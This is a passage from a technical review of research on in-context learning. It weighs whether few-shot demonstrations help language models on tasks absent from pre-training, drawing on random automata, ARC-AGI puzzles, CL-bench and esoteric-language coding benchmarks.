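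The two abilities can also interfere with each other during pre-training. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) tested intermediate versions of models such as Pythia and OLMo-7B with random and abstract labels. One score often rose while the other fell, in some models more than half the time. Models with more intense competition between the two abilities tended to end up worse at in-context learning (a correlation of −0.59), though with so few models this is only suggestive. Competition was generally weaker in the larger Pythia models.

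### Formal tasks with up to 100 examples

With reviews and news stories, a model can rely on what it has already learned about language. To limit this, de Wynter used nine formal tasks with inputs such as binary strings, grids and arbitrary symbols. The tasks included deciding whether a string has an even number of zeros, whether one string is the reverse of another and whether a list of moves solves a maze. The models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE. Each model made 1.89 million predictions, from prompts with 0 to 100 examples.

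Accuracy generally peaked at 50 to 100 examples, far more than most few-shot tests provide. On one maze task, average accuracy without instructions in the prompt rose from 9% with two examples to 77% with 100. Many of the errors with few examples were answers in the wrong format, so part of the gain may have come from learning the required format.

De Wynter also replaced the instructions with nonsense. TechTalks' *Is LLM in-context learning real learning?* (2025) quotes one of these prompts, which begins "Every zumpus is a shumpus." Accuracy started low but approached that of the normal prompts as more examples were added, so the models could infer a good deal from the examples without a task description. When de Wynter put nonsense into worked reasoning steps as well, average accuracy was only 23%.

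The next table compares the language models with simple learners (decision trees, nearest-neighbour classifiers and small neural networks) on the five tasks where de Wynter tested both. For the language models, it gives the highest average across models and the best result from any single model.

| Task | Language models, average (%) | Best language model (%) | Best simple learner (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
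| Even number of zeros | 80 | 90 | 95 |
| Finding a fixed pattern | 94 | 96 | 87 |
| Reversed strings | 61 | 77 | 72 |
| Stack operations | 73 | 92 | 72 |
| Checking a vending machine's balance | 81 | 94 | 84 |

The simple learners beat the average language model on three of the five tasks, but they beat the best language model only on the first. The comparison also favours the simple learners because they trained on 2,000 examples, while no prompt had more than 100. The results show that in-context learning can be unreliable, but not that it makes worse use of each example than the simple learners do.

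De Wynter then drew the test questions from distributions increasingly unlike that of the examples. Accuracy fell with every type of normal prompt. It fell about three times as steeply when the examples included reasoning steps as when they gave only inputs and answers, even though reasoning steps had produced the best scores on several tasks. De Wynter concludes that the models learned regularities of the particular prompt more than the general rule. An example that helps with similar questions may therefore help little with others in the same task.

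The four models are all older ones, and de Wynter left out reasoning models. The formal tasks may not be rare. Checking for an even number of zeros is a standard textbook exercise, and changing the symbols doesn't remove it from the pre-training data. Tests with randomly generated formal languages avoid this problem.

### Reading label tests on rare tasks

Most of these experiments used common tasks, on which a model may not need the labels. The effect of random labels is harder to interpret on a rare task, because they can make little difference either when the model doesn't need correct labels or when it can't learn from them.

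| Accuracy with correct labels | Accuracy with random labels | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The model already knew the task |
| High | Near chance | The model learned the rule from the demonstrations |
| Near chance | Near chance | The model neither knew the rule nor learned it |

The coverage hypothesis predicts the third row for rare tasks, while successful task learning would produce the second. Testing zero-shot, correct-label and random-label prompts on tasks with measured coverage could distinguish the two. None of the label studies above did this, so they can't show how the benefit of correct labels changes with coverage.

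These experiments include two mappings that were almost certainly absent from pre-training. Models learned to tell which of two people wrote a private message, but LLaMA2-70B learned nothing from reviews with altered text. The messages were in ordinary language, so the models had to pick up only the differences between the two people. To learn from the altered reviews, LLaMA2-70B would have had to learn what the words meant. Few-shot examples can therefore work or fail when pre-training did not cover the exact mapping, and the amount of familiar material in the input seems to matter more.

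Label tests are also harder to apply to many of the rare tasks that people care about. A model can pick up the short list of possible answers in a classification prompt even from random labels, but a program or a translation has no such list. A random answer would also remove evidence about vocabulary and grammar, so accuracy could fall for that reason and not just because the link between question and answer is lost.

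Recent work on images suggests that the content of demonstrations matters, not just their format. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL 32B, a model that processes pictures and text, on counting objects. Demonstrations of most other tasks lowered its accuracy below the zero-shot level, and the best, on animal colours, added only 2.5 points. Counting examples transferred better, even when they used a different type of image. With 16 demonstrations, blanking out the pictures also lowered accuracy below the zero-shot level on counting, colours and shapes, so a longer prompt in the right format was not enough to improve accuracy.

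## Tests on invented tasks

Researchers can invent a task, or draw one at random, so that its exact rule is very unlikely to be in any corpus. Models often learn a good deal from demonstrations of these tasks, which they could not do if demonstrations only selected tasks learned in pre-training. By late 2026, the best models could solve nearly all of one well-known set of such tasks. But the invented tasks mostly consist of familiar parts, and models do much better with prior information about the kind of rule involved.

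### Languages drawn at random

Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama (2025), in *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning*, used some of the simplest rules that require any memory. A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time and moves between a fixed number of states. If it ends in an "accepting" state, the string belongs to its language. For example, an automaton with three states can add up symbols worth a = 0, b = 1 and c = 2, keep only the remainder after division by 3, and accept when the remainder is 0. Here it reads the string "bcabbab", with an output of 1 for the accepting state and 0 for the other two:

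| Symbol | b | c | a | b | b | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State (remainder) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Output | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ? |

The missing output is 1. In the labelling task, a model gets 30 symbols and the first 29 outputs, but not the states, and must produce the 30th output. In the completion task, it gets 30 accepted strings of ten symbols and the first five symbols of a new string. It must add one to five more symbols so that the automaton accepts the whole string.

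Gupta and colleagues drew automata at random from those with three states and three symbols. These tasks are probably absent from the training data, but this isn't certain, because only 78,786 such automata exist and the remainder automaton is a textbook example. The tasks are simple, unlike the deliberately awkward languages of EsoLang-Bench, so difficulty is unlikely to explain failure.

The main comparison is with n-gram models, which only match short runs of characters. A 3-gram takes the last two characters of the prompt, finds earlier places where they occur and copies whatever usually came next. In the example, the prompt ends in "0b", and the only earlier "0b" came before a 0, so the 3-gram wrongly predicts 0. It can't distinguish remainder 1 from remainder 2, because both have the output 0.

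| Method | Labelling (%) | Completion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Search through all possible automata | 96.4 | 100.0 |
| 6-gram | 93.5 | 91.7 |
| 4-gram | 91.1 | 89.6 |
| 3-gram | 87.0 | 87.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.7 | 73.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.9 | 82.8 |
| GPT-5 | 83.6 | 77.9 |
| o3-mini | 74.7 | 81.1 |
| Best constant answer (labelling) or random string (completion) | 68.9 | 53.3 |

Of the 25 or so language models in the study, Qwen2.5-7B was the best at labelling and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best at completion, but neither matched a 4-gram model. The three proprietary models were each tested on only 30 automata, so their scores are uncertain by about four to six points. Model size made little difference to labelling, where Llama 3 scored 87.5% with 8 billion parameters and 87.7% with 70 billion.

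Still, most of the models did far better than a constant answer. Without any outputs in the prompt, a model could only guess, so the examples must have helped substantially on rules that pre-training probably never supplied. This counts against the strong form of the activation account. But the models gained less from the examples than a method that only matches characters, and this still needs explaining. The transformer design is probably not the reason, since Gupta and colleagues cite work in which transformers trained specifically on larger automata learned new ones from the prompt better than n-grams did.

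### Telling the model what kind of rule to expect

These scores came from prompts that presented the problem as a plain sequence to continue, sometimes with a request to think step by step. Gupta and colleagues also tried prompts that explain the structure. In one, they told the model that a three-state automaton produced the outputs. In another, they described a house with three rooms, each with red or green walls and three portals that always lead to the same rooms.

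On the labelling task, o3-mini improved from 74.7% to 92.4% with the house description. GPT-5 rose from 83.6% to about 97% with either description, which is as good as searching through every automaton. The older models without built-in reasoning hardly improved.

GPT-5 still had to work out which automaton produced the outputs. In principle, about 16 well-chosen yes-or-no answers can single out one of 78,786 possibilities, and the prompt contained 29 outputs. So GPT-5 could learn a random rule from examples once it was given a description of the kind of rule. In Bayesian terms, the description raised the prior probability of the right family, and the outputs identified the automaton within it. Finite automata are standard material in computer science, so here, as in the regression experiments, the model learned a new member of a familiar family.

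Results on the completion task fit this explanation less well. GPT-5 improved from 77.9% to 87.5% with the house description but fell to 66.0% when the prompt described the automaton, and o3-mini did worse with either description. Accepted strings don't show which states the automaton passes through, so the structure is harder to use.

A rule can also be common in pre-training and still go unrecognised when the task's presentation hides it. Gupta and colleagues tested the remainder automaton separately on 1,000 strings, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the house description, a smaller Mistral model and a 6-gram. All three did worse on it than on the average automaton. Remainders certainly appeared many times in Claude's training data, but none of its 1,000 explanations mentioned sums or the term "mod". It mostly learned local regularities, for example that "a" leaves the output unchanged. It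 was right 93.5% of the time where such regularities determined the answer, and 43.8% of the time elsewhere.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that language models have learned particular languages but no general theory of language. This seems reasonable for the older models, but GPT-5, the newest model they tested (August 2025), succeeded with the descriptions. Its success suggests a narrower failure to come up with the right kind of rule unprompted.

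### New meanings for familiar words

In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), Lepori, Linzen and colleagues tested whether models can use meanings that exist only in the prompt. They placed unrelated everyday words on a hidden line or grid. If the line is river, coat, apple, drum, candle, the prompt lists many neighbouring pairs in random order, such as "apple drum" and "coat river", from which a reader could reconstruct the line. For a grid, the prompt lists the words along a random walk from neighbour to neighbour.

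In the task Lepori and colleagues call adaptive world modelling, a list of words is followed by a few demonstrations of a rule, usually ten. If the rule is to move two places along, the demonstrations might be "river → apple" and "coat → drum", and the answer to "apple → ?" is "candle". "Apple" and "candle" never appear side by side in the list, so the model can't simply copy the pair. The lines and grids used in the tests had 16 or 25 words.

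Lepori and colleagues first checked whether open models (Gemma 3 and OLMo 2) had picked up the hidden layout, using the ratio

E = Σ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² over neighbouring pairs / Σ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² over all pairs

Here hᵢ is the model's internal vector for word i, averaged over its recent occurrences. E generally fell as the prompt grew longer, so the vectors for neighboring words on the hidden grid moved closer together.

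But the models could make little use of this map. They reliably continued a walk when they could do so immediately. They often failed when the walk was in the user's message and the answer had to come in a separate reply, only a few tokens later, even though the internal map was just as good. On adaptive world modelling, the open models reached about 40% on the 4-by-4 grid and generally did poorly elsewhere. Even 40% is unimpressive for a one-step rule, because picking a neighbour at random is right 33% of the time.

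Some of the open models scored above 75% on the small grid when the prompt stated the coordinates of every word, so they could often learn the rule itself. The map was weaker in the vectors for words in the demonstrations than in the vectors for the same words in the walk. This suggests that the models did worse without the coordinates because the words had lost part of their new meaning by the time the models had to use it.

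Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, did better but were far from reliable. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and two versions of Gemini 2.5 had some success on lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. When given the coordinates, both Gemini models answered almost perfectly. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, they usually recognised a grid of the right size, though they could be marked correct without placing any word correctly. Telling the models the size of the grid, and that the examples mapped one position to another, improved their accuracy but did not make it perfect.

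Low coverage of the parts is an unlikely explanation here, since grids and rules such as "two steps down" are both common. The unfamiliar part is reconstructing a layout from a long list and then using it for another purpose. Unlike the tests of multi-step arithmetic, these prompts supplied no plan, and reconstructing a grid from 1,500 tokens of random walk is laborious in itself. The experiment can't show whether a model trained on many such puzzles would solve them easily.

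### New rulebooks in the prompt

Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested new knowledge instead of new patterns. For CL-bench, specialists wrote 500 contexts, averaging about 10,000 tokens, and 1,899 tasks that depend on them. To keep the answers out of pre-training, they invented material (such as a programming language), altered real facts and definitions, or chose very recent or obscure documents. Without the context, the model they tested solved fewer than 1% of the tasks.

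In one case, the context is the manual for a fictional fleet of delivery drones, and the user demands an urgent delivery using a function that does not exist. Gemini 3 Pro rightly refused to use the function, but its alternative plan left out a required airspace request and the drone's number and destination. The plan met only two of the four criteria.

Dou and colleagues tested ten models, which solved 17.2% of the tasks on average. The best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. Few later scores have been published. The *CL-bench* page of the website LLM Stats lists only one, 20.5% for MiniMax M3 in June 2026, which is too little to show how well the leading models of late 2026 perform.

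These scores are low partly because the marking is strict. *CL-bench* counts a task as solved only if the answer meets every criterion, and each task has about 17. A model that met each criterion 90% of the time, independently of the others, would solve about 17% of tasks (0.9¹⁷). Real errors probably cluster, so a model that solves 17% of tasks likely meets fewer than 90% of the criteria.

Many failures also had little to do with new knowledge. Over a third of GPT-5.1's failed answers broke formatting instructions, and scores fell as the input grew longer. Dou and colleagues did not include equally long and demanding tasks about familiar subjects, so their results don't isolate the effect of novelty on scores. Scores did rise from under 1% when models were given the context, so models can use material they never saw in training. But most of this material is stated rules and facts, so the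 results are only indirect evidence about few-shot examples.

The category closest to few-shot learning requires models to find a law in data or to work within a simulated environment. The average score there was 11.8%, about six points below the other categories. Dou and colleagues take this as evidence that discovering a rule is harder than applying a stated one, which agrees with the experiments on automata and hidden grids. But within this category, GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of the tasks based on experimental data, well above its overall score, and only 16.8% of those based on observational records.

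Dou and colleagues point out that only the knowledge in CL-bench is new, and the model must supply the reasoning to apply it. A fictional legal code, for example, still has articles, precedents and parties to a dispute.

### Grid puzzles with a new rule each time

The ARC-AGI puzzles test learning from demonstrations more directly. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three, in which the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has two attempts to produce the output for a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), people write every puzzle by hand with its own rule, and the official scores come from puzzles that are not public. Solvers need no language or factual knowledge, only basic notions such as objects, shapes and small numbers.

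Progress was slow at first. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), scores on the original set stayed below 20% until 2024. A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025, with puzzles that combine rules in more complex ways. ARC Prize's *Results*, published by the organisation that runs the benchmark, includes these scores from autumn 2026:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 (%) | ARC-AGI-2 (%) | ARC-AGI-3 (%) |
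|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5 | 95.8 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5 | 94.2 | 99.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5 | 93.8 | 97.7 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5 | 81.7 | 2.6 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 22.7 | 1.9 | – |

Solvers can only infer the rule of an ARC-AGI-1 or ARC-AGI-2 puzzle from its demonstrations, so the zero-shot score should be close to zero and almost the whole score is few-shot gain. The leading models therefore gain over 90 points on puzzles whose exact rules were probably absent from pre-training. As in the regression experiments, demonstrations worked without coverage of the exact task.

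These models may also use the demonstrations to test a rule after inferring it. A solver can apply the rule to the example pairs and revise it if the outputs don't match, whereas an ordinary few-shot prompt provides no such feedback. Chollet and colleagues verified a system from the company Poetiq that proposes and refines answers in a similar loop. The system raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54% without changing the model, but the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31.

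### Practice on similar puzzles

A private puzzle can be new to a model even when its format and type of rule are familiar. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) describes several collections of artificial ARC-style puzzles. One generates unlimited new examples of the public training rules, and another uses programs written by a language model to create new puzzles. NVARC, the winner of the 2025 competition, trained on 3.26 million puzzle samples and then trained further on each test puzzle's demonstrations. This further training changes the weights, so NVARC's score of 24% on ARC-AGI-2 did not come from in-context learning alone.

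Developers of commercial models rarely disclose such training, but there are signs of it. When Chollet and colleagues tested Gemini 3, their prompts contained grids of digits and mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, as in the standard ARC colour code. They infer that the model's training data included plenty of ARC material, but they can't tell how much this raised its score or whether the developer included it deliberately.

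*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) reports a preliminary test of the same concern. Replacing the digits in the grids with symbols such as "!" substantially lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, even though the rules stayed the same. The model had probably adapted to the usual notation, but symbols may also be harder to process as a grid, even for a model with no ARC training.

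Chollet and colleagues conclude more broadly that AI reasoning remains limited by "knowledge coverage". They think models can adapt to tasks somewhat removed from what they have learned, as long as pre-training covered the wider domain. This version of the coverage hypothesis applies to families of tasks and is consistent with the small-model experiments. The colour codes support it only weakly, since they show that Gemini 3 had learned the format but not that it would have failed without having learned it.

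Some puzzles can be solved without pre-training. CompressARC, a network with 76,000 parameters, starts from random weights and trains only on the puzzle it is solving. It solves at least 20% of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 4% of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Like NVARC, it learns by changing its weights, but its results show that when a network's design suits the grids, a few demonstrations can contain enough information to solve a puzzle without stored knowledge of similar ones.

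*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a third version of the benchmark, which replaces the grid puzzles with turn-based games. The games have no demonstrations, instructions or stated goal, so players have to discover the rules by acting. Practice on grid puzzles did not carry over well at first. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 in July 2026 but 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Earlier that year, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores below 1% for both models.

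In September, GPT-6 reached 99.95%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the largest model in that family needed fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of the levels and invented a compact notation to keep track of each game's rules. The model scored at most 62.7% when it could carry only its own notes from one request to the next, and up to 99.9% when it also kept its hidden reasoning, so part of the improvement came from the test conditions. Even 62.7% is far above the scores of a few months earlier.

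This is good evidence that a current model can work out unfamiliar rules from what it observes in its context. But the games have fixed, predictable mechanics, and OpenAI has not disclosed whether it trained the model on similar ones. Random automata could help settle how much such practice matters. With more than three states, the number of possible automata soon grows too large for any corpus to contain most of them. The experimenters could compare how the newest models perform with and without a description of the rule.

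## Tests on rarely used programming languages

Programming languages with few users are a more natural test of the coverage hypothesis than invented puzzles. Their rules are public, some people write in them for fun, and a computer can mark every answer. In the best-known test, EsoLang-Bench, few-shot examples hardly helped. Sharma and Chopra took this as support for the hypothesis, but most of the scores were zero. Three months later, a follow-up study reported scores of up to 100% on the same problems for models that could run their programs and use Python.

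### Eighty problems in five languages

Sharma and Chopra wrote 80 short programming problems, with 20 in each of four tiers. An Easy problem might ask for the sum of two integers, a Medium one for a factorial, a Hard one for the number of primes up to N, and an Extra-Hard one for the longest increasing subsequence of a list. Models had to solve them in five esoteric languages, which people designed as jokes or puzzles:

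- Brainfuck has eight one-character commands, which move along a row of memory cells and change the numbers in them.
- Befunge-98 lays its commands out on a grid, and a program can run across it in four directions.
- Whitespace consists entirely of spaces, tabs and line breaks.
- Unlambda has no variables, only functions applied to other functions.
- Shakespeare programs look like plays, and the characters' dialogue performs the calculations.

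The measure of pre-training coverage was the number of public repositories, or project folders, on the code-sharing site GitHub. Python had over 10 million, and the esoteric languages had 1,000 to 100,000 times fewer.

The five models were GPT-5.2, o4-mini, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2. Each prompt contained documentation for the language and a description of the problem, and the few-shot version added three solved programs. A model had one attempt and could not run its program first. It got credit only if the output matched exactly in all six tests.

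The four models with published scores solved between 98.8% and 100% of the same problems in Python. In the esoteric languages, scores with these prompts ranged from 0% to 8.8%, and every solved problem was rated Easy. The best score rose to 11.2% when GPT-5.2 could revise its Befunge-98 programs up to five times after seeing the test results.

### A gain of a quarter of a point

Sharma and Chopra report an average few-shot gain of 0.8 percentage points (p = 0.505), a difference that could easily arise by chance. Converting their published scores back into numbers of solved problems gives a smaller gain.

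| Language | Solved without demonstrations (of 400) | Solved with three demonstrations (of 400) |
|---|---|---|
| Befunge-98 | 13 | 17 |
| Brainfuck | 8 | 9 |
| Shakespeare | 5 | 4 |
| Unlambda | 0 | 1 |
| Whitespace | 0 | 0 |
| Total (of 2,000) | 26 | 31 |

The average gain is therefore (31 − 26)/2,000, or 0.25 percentage points. All of it comes from GPT-5.2 on Befunge-98, which went from two solved problems to seven, because the other changes cancel out. The score changed in only nine of the 25 combinations of model and language, rising in five and falling in four. With so few changes, a high p-value is weak evidence that demonstrations don't help.

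It is also unclear which models produced these scores. The paper's May 2026 revision lists newer versions of three of them (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5), but reports the same zero-shot and few-shot results for Brainfuck and Befunge-98 as the first version. Newer models are unlikely to have solved exactly the same number of problems in every case.

### Scores at both ends of the scale

Testing the gain claim requires a common task for comparison. EsoLang-Bench provides one by also testing the models in Python, with and without demonstrations. Demonstrations added 0 points in Python for all four models, and 0.25 points in five very rare languages. Neither figure is informative, because the models already solved nearly every Python problem without demonstrations, and their scores in the rare languages were near the floor.

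The floor effect is severe. No model solved any of the 60 problems above the Easy tier, with or without demonstrations, so only the Easy problems, a quarter of the benchmark, could show a gain. On those, the gain was one point. The scoring also hides partial progress. In one later session, a model's first Brainfuck program for adding two integers passed two of the six tests, which would count the same as passing none.

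The zero-shot prompts also contained examples, because the documentation in them included worked examples for each language. For Brainfuck, these included short programs for tasks such as adding two digits. The few-shot gain in this study is therefore the benefit of adding three more programs. Those programs were very simple. In Unlambda, they printed "Hello World", repeated a line and greeted someone by name, which provides little help with arithmetic.

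Sharma and Chopra write that they chose demonstrations that did not reveal solutions to the test problems, but the demonstrations they list are all among the benchmark's 80 problems. Copying those programs would have solved 75 problems (three for each of five models in each of five languages), yet the models solved only 31 in total. Perhaps the prompts left out a demonstration when it was the problem being tested. If they didn't, the models often failed to copy a program from the prompt, and a lack of knowledge about the language would be an odd explanation for that.

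In another test, the models made eight attempts at each problem with more random variation, and they still solved no problems in three of the five languages. Sharma and Chopra infer that no other choice of demonstrations could have helped. This doesn't follow, because repeated attempts with the same prompt don't show what a model would do with a different one.

Sharma and Chopra nevertheless conclude, in their abstract for a 2026 conference, that in-context learning "primarily activates training priors". They cite Min and colleagues as showing that in-context learning depends on pre-training coverage, but that study only suggested this. The main text of EsoLang-Bench says more cautiously that demonstrations "may not compensate" for missing knowledge.

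### Is Whitespace rarer than Befunge-98?

If scarce training data explains the low scores, they should be lowest in the rarest languages. Sharma and Chopra report this pattern, with a sharp drop for languages with fewer than 200 repositories. But on 4 May 2026, GitHub had 125 repositories tagged as Whitespace and only 86 tagged as Befunge-98. Both are below 200, yet Befunge-98 had the highest scores. Sharma and Chopra still describe it as having more online presence than Whitespace.

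The counts are rough. Tagging is optional, so they may miss some repositories. "Whitespace" is also a common programming term, so some of the 125 repositories may contain tools for formatting spaces in code. Models also learn about languages from manuals and forum posts, which a count of repositories leaves out. The counts therefore don't establish that Befunge-98 has better coverage than Whitespace, though it may well have.

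The types of error are weaker evidence than they first appear, because they also depend on how permissive a language's syntax is. In Brainfuck, most programs ran but gave the wrong output, while in Unlambda and Whitespace about 90% or more failed before running. Sharma and Chopra suggest that a model learns a language's syntax from a little coverage but learns nothing from almost none. But Brainfuck treats everything except its eight commands as a comment, so nearly any text with balanced brackets will run, and syntax errors should be rare however much Brainfuck was in the training data. Sharma and Chopra also attribute 93.4% of errors in Befunge-98 to programs that failed while running, but the benchmark's website gives a different breakdown.

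A more specific explanation for the failures in Whitespace is that the models put visible text in their answers, such as an English introduction or the marks that format a block of code, even when told to output only spaces, tabs and line breaks. Sharma and Chopra checked that the models' tokenisers could reproduce a correct program exactly, so tokenisation was probably not the cause. They also say that the interpreter, the program that runs the code, rejected any visible character, although they describe the language as ignoring such characters. If it did, this may account for some of the zeros. An interpreter that ignored visible characters might not have helped much, because it would still treat the spaces between English words as commands.

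### Difficulty as an alternative explanation

Adding two integers takes one line of Python. In Brainfuck, the program reads the numbers one character at a time, so it has to convert the characters into digits, handle minus signs and carrying, and convert the result back into characters. One correct solution, written with the help of Python, was 24,500 characters long. The four tiers of EsoLang-Bench reflect the difficulty of the underlying algorithm, not the work of expressing it in each language. So the near-perfect scores in Python show that the models could solve the problems, but not that they would find Brainfuck easy if it were common.

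Sharma and Chopra reply that difficulty alone doesn't reduce leading models' scores to single digits. They point to AI systems that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad or discovered better algorithms, and to models' high accuracy in less common languages such as Rust. They also cite a test in which scores fell gradually from about 1.0 to 0.2 as problems required more steps.

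These comparisons show that models can solve hard problems, but not that they can keep track of thousands of symbols in a language without variable names. Rust is less common than Python but still has variables and functions. An IMO proof may need more insight than a Brainfuck program for adding integers, but one misplaced symbol is less likely to ruin the proof.

A clearer test would use two languages that are equally awkward but differ in how much training data they have. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that a causal conclusion would require a controlled experiment, for example with an artificial mini-language of matched complexity that appears more or less often in training. This experiment would be close to the ideal test of the coverage hypothesis, lacking only the few-shot comparison.

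One of the benchmark's creators wrote solutions to most of the problems using only the documentation and an interpreter. This suggests that the documentation was sufficient, at least for someone who could test each program and try again, which the models in the few-shot test could not do.

### The same problems with an interpreter

*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested six coding agents on the 80 problems. A coding agent is a language model with software that lets it edit files, run commands and read the results. The study left out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow.

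Each agent worked through the problems in a fixed order and kept its files between problems. It could run its programs without limit and had three submissions per problem, after which it received only the number of hidden tests passed, out of six. The instructions included a guide to the language with short code patterns, but no solved problems. The table shows how many of the 80 problems each agent solved ("xhigh" is a setting that allows a lot of reasoning).

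| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | All four (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 xhigh | 80 | 80 | 80 | 79 | 99.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80 | 70 | 64 | 64 | 86.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80 | 56 | 64 | 12 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71 | 17 | 11 | 5 | 32.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 24.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 11.3 |

Two further sessions with each agent gave almost the same numbers, never varying by more than two problems.

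No model had solved anything in Whitespace before, but it was now the easiest language, and three of the agents solved every problem in it. Brainfuck was the hardest or joint hardest for five of the six agents, even though it has the best coverage of the four languages. Sharma and colleagues counted files in a public collection of code and found roughly 10 Brainfuck files for every million Python files, compared with 1 for Befunge-98, 1 for Whitespace and 0.1 for Shakespeare. So coverage did not predict accuracy among these four languages, at least when agents had tools. The difference in coverage between Python and all four is far larger, and this study does not rule out that a difference of that size affects accuracy.

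The spread in scores between agents is also hard to explain by coverage alone. Haiku, Sonnet and Opus come from the same company and may have trained on much the same public code, but they solved 4, 12 and 64 of the Brainfuck problems. But the tasks inserted into OLMo showed that larger models can learn more from rare data, so the stronger agents may have learned more Brainfuck in pre-training.

### Writing Brainfuck in Python

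The strongest agents often avoided writing Brainfuck or Befunge-98 themselves. Instead, they used metaprogramming, which means writing a program whose output is another program. Here is a simplified example of such a generator in Python:

```
def add(src, dst):
    move_to(src); emit("[-")
    move_to(dst); emit("+")
    move_to(src); emit("]")
```

This function adds the number in one memory cell to another cell by repeatedly taking 1 from the first and adding 1 to the second. If the pointer is at cell 0, `add(1, 0)` produces the Brainfuck code `>[-<+>]`. The function `move_to` calculates how many arrows to print, so the agent can name each cell instead of counting positions.

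Claude Opus 4.6 wrote its first three Brainfuck programs directly, each between 5 and 115 characters long. Its 1,884-character program for adding two integers failed the hidden tests. Opus then wrote a small Python library that stores numbers digit by digit, and used it to generate the 24,500-character program that passed. In Whitespace, it built a generator before attempting the first problem, which also avoided having to type invisible characters.

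The agents could reuse this code throughout the session. In another Opus session, with looser rules about skipping problems, the model needed the lowest common multiple of two numbers. It already had code for multiplication and for the greatest common divisor, so it planned to divide one number by their greatest common divisor and multiply the result by the other. Once the generator worked, solving a new Brainfuck problem mostly meant combining operations the agents already had code for.

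To test how much generators mattered, Sharma and colleagues banned them and required the two strongest agents to write the esoteric code directly. In Brainfuck, Opus fell from 64 solved problems to 27, and GPT-5.4 fell from 79 to 29. Scores in Befunge-98 also dropped sharply. Generators written in languages other than Python also worked. Opus solved 63 Brainfuck problems with JavaScript and 55 with Rust, while GPT-5.4 solved 77 with JavaScript and 79 with Rust.

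The experimenters enforced the ban partly by removing access to the command line, which may have made it harder for the agents to test their programs. The missing generators may therefore not account for the whole drop. Even so, the scores under the ban were far above those in the first study. Only 20 of the problems are Easy, so Opus must have solved at least seven harder ones in Brainfuck, and GPT-5.4 at least nine. In the first study, no model solved any problem above the Easy tier, which Sharma and Chopra took as a sign of "fundamental limitations".

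### Helper code and written advice

The weaker agents may have done badly because they did not think of writing a generator, or because they could not build one that worked. Sharma and colleagues tested this by giving three of them help based on what the strongest agents had done. In one condition, the agents received written advice to treat Python as a compiler, to store numbers as separate digits, to keep a fixed plan of the memory cells and to test cases such as zero and negative numbers. In the other, they also received a small library of working Python code. Neither condition included solved problems or answers to the hidden tests.

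| Agent | Language | No help | Written advice | Advice and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The advice made almost no difference, even though it described in some detail what the library would do. With the code, Sonnet solved as many Brainfuck problems as Opus had solved without help. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini could evidently use a generator once they had the basic parts, but they made too many mistakes building those parts themselves. Agents given only the advice often wrote a generator, but it produced faulty code, or they patched its output by hand.

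This fits the theory that a model reaches a task absent from its training data in steps, and that one poorly learned step can ruin the result. The helper code took over translating basic operations into Brainfuck, which the agents did badly, and left them to write Python, which they knew well. Haiku still failed, so reliable parts are not enough if the model can't combine them.

The explanation is less clear for Befunge-98. Its library contained only a simulator for running programs, and the agents already had an interpreter. GPT-5.4 mini still went from solving 15 problems to solving 64. Perhaps the simulator made it easier to test programs from within Python, or the simulator's code specified the rules of Befunge-98 more precisely than the guide did.

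These results are the strongest evidence from esoteric languages that material in a model's context can help a great deal on a rare task. Sonnet solved 52 more Brainfuck problems, a gain of 65 percentage points. But the helper code contains tools instead of problems paired with solutions, so it isn't a set of demonstrations in the usual sense and doesn't refute the claim that demonstrations fail when coverage is low. The results do show that a few simple examples are a poor test of whether the model can learn from its context at all.

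### What changed between the two studies

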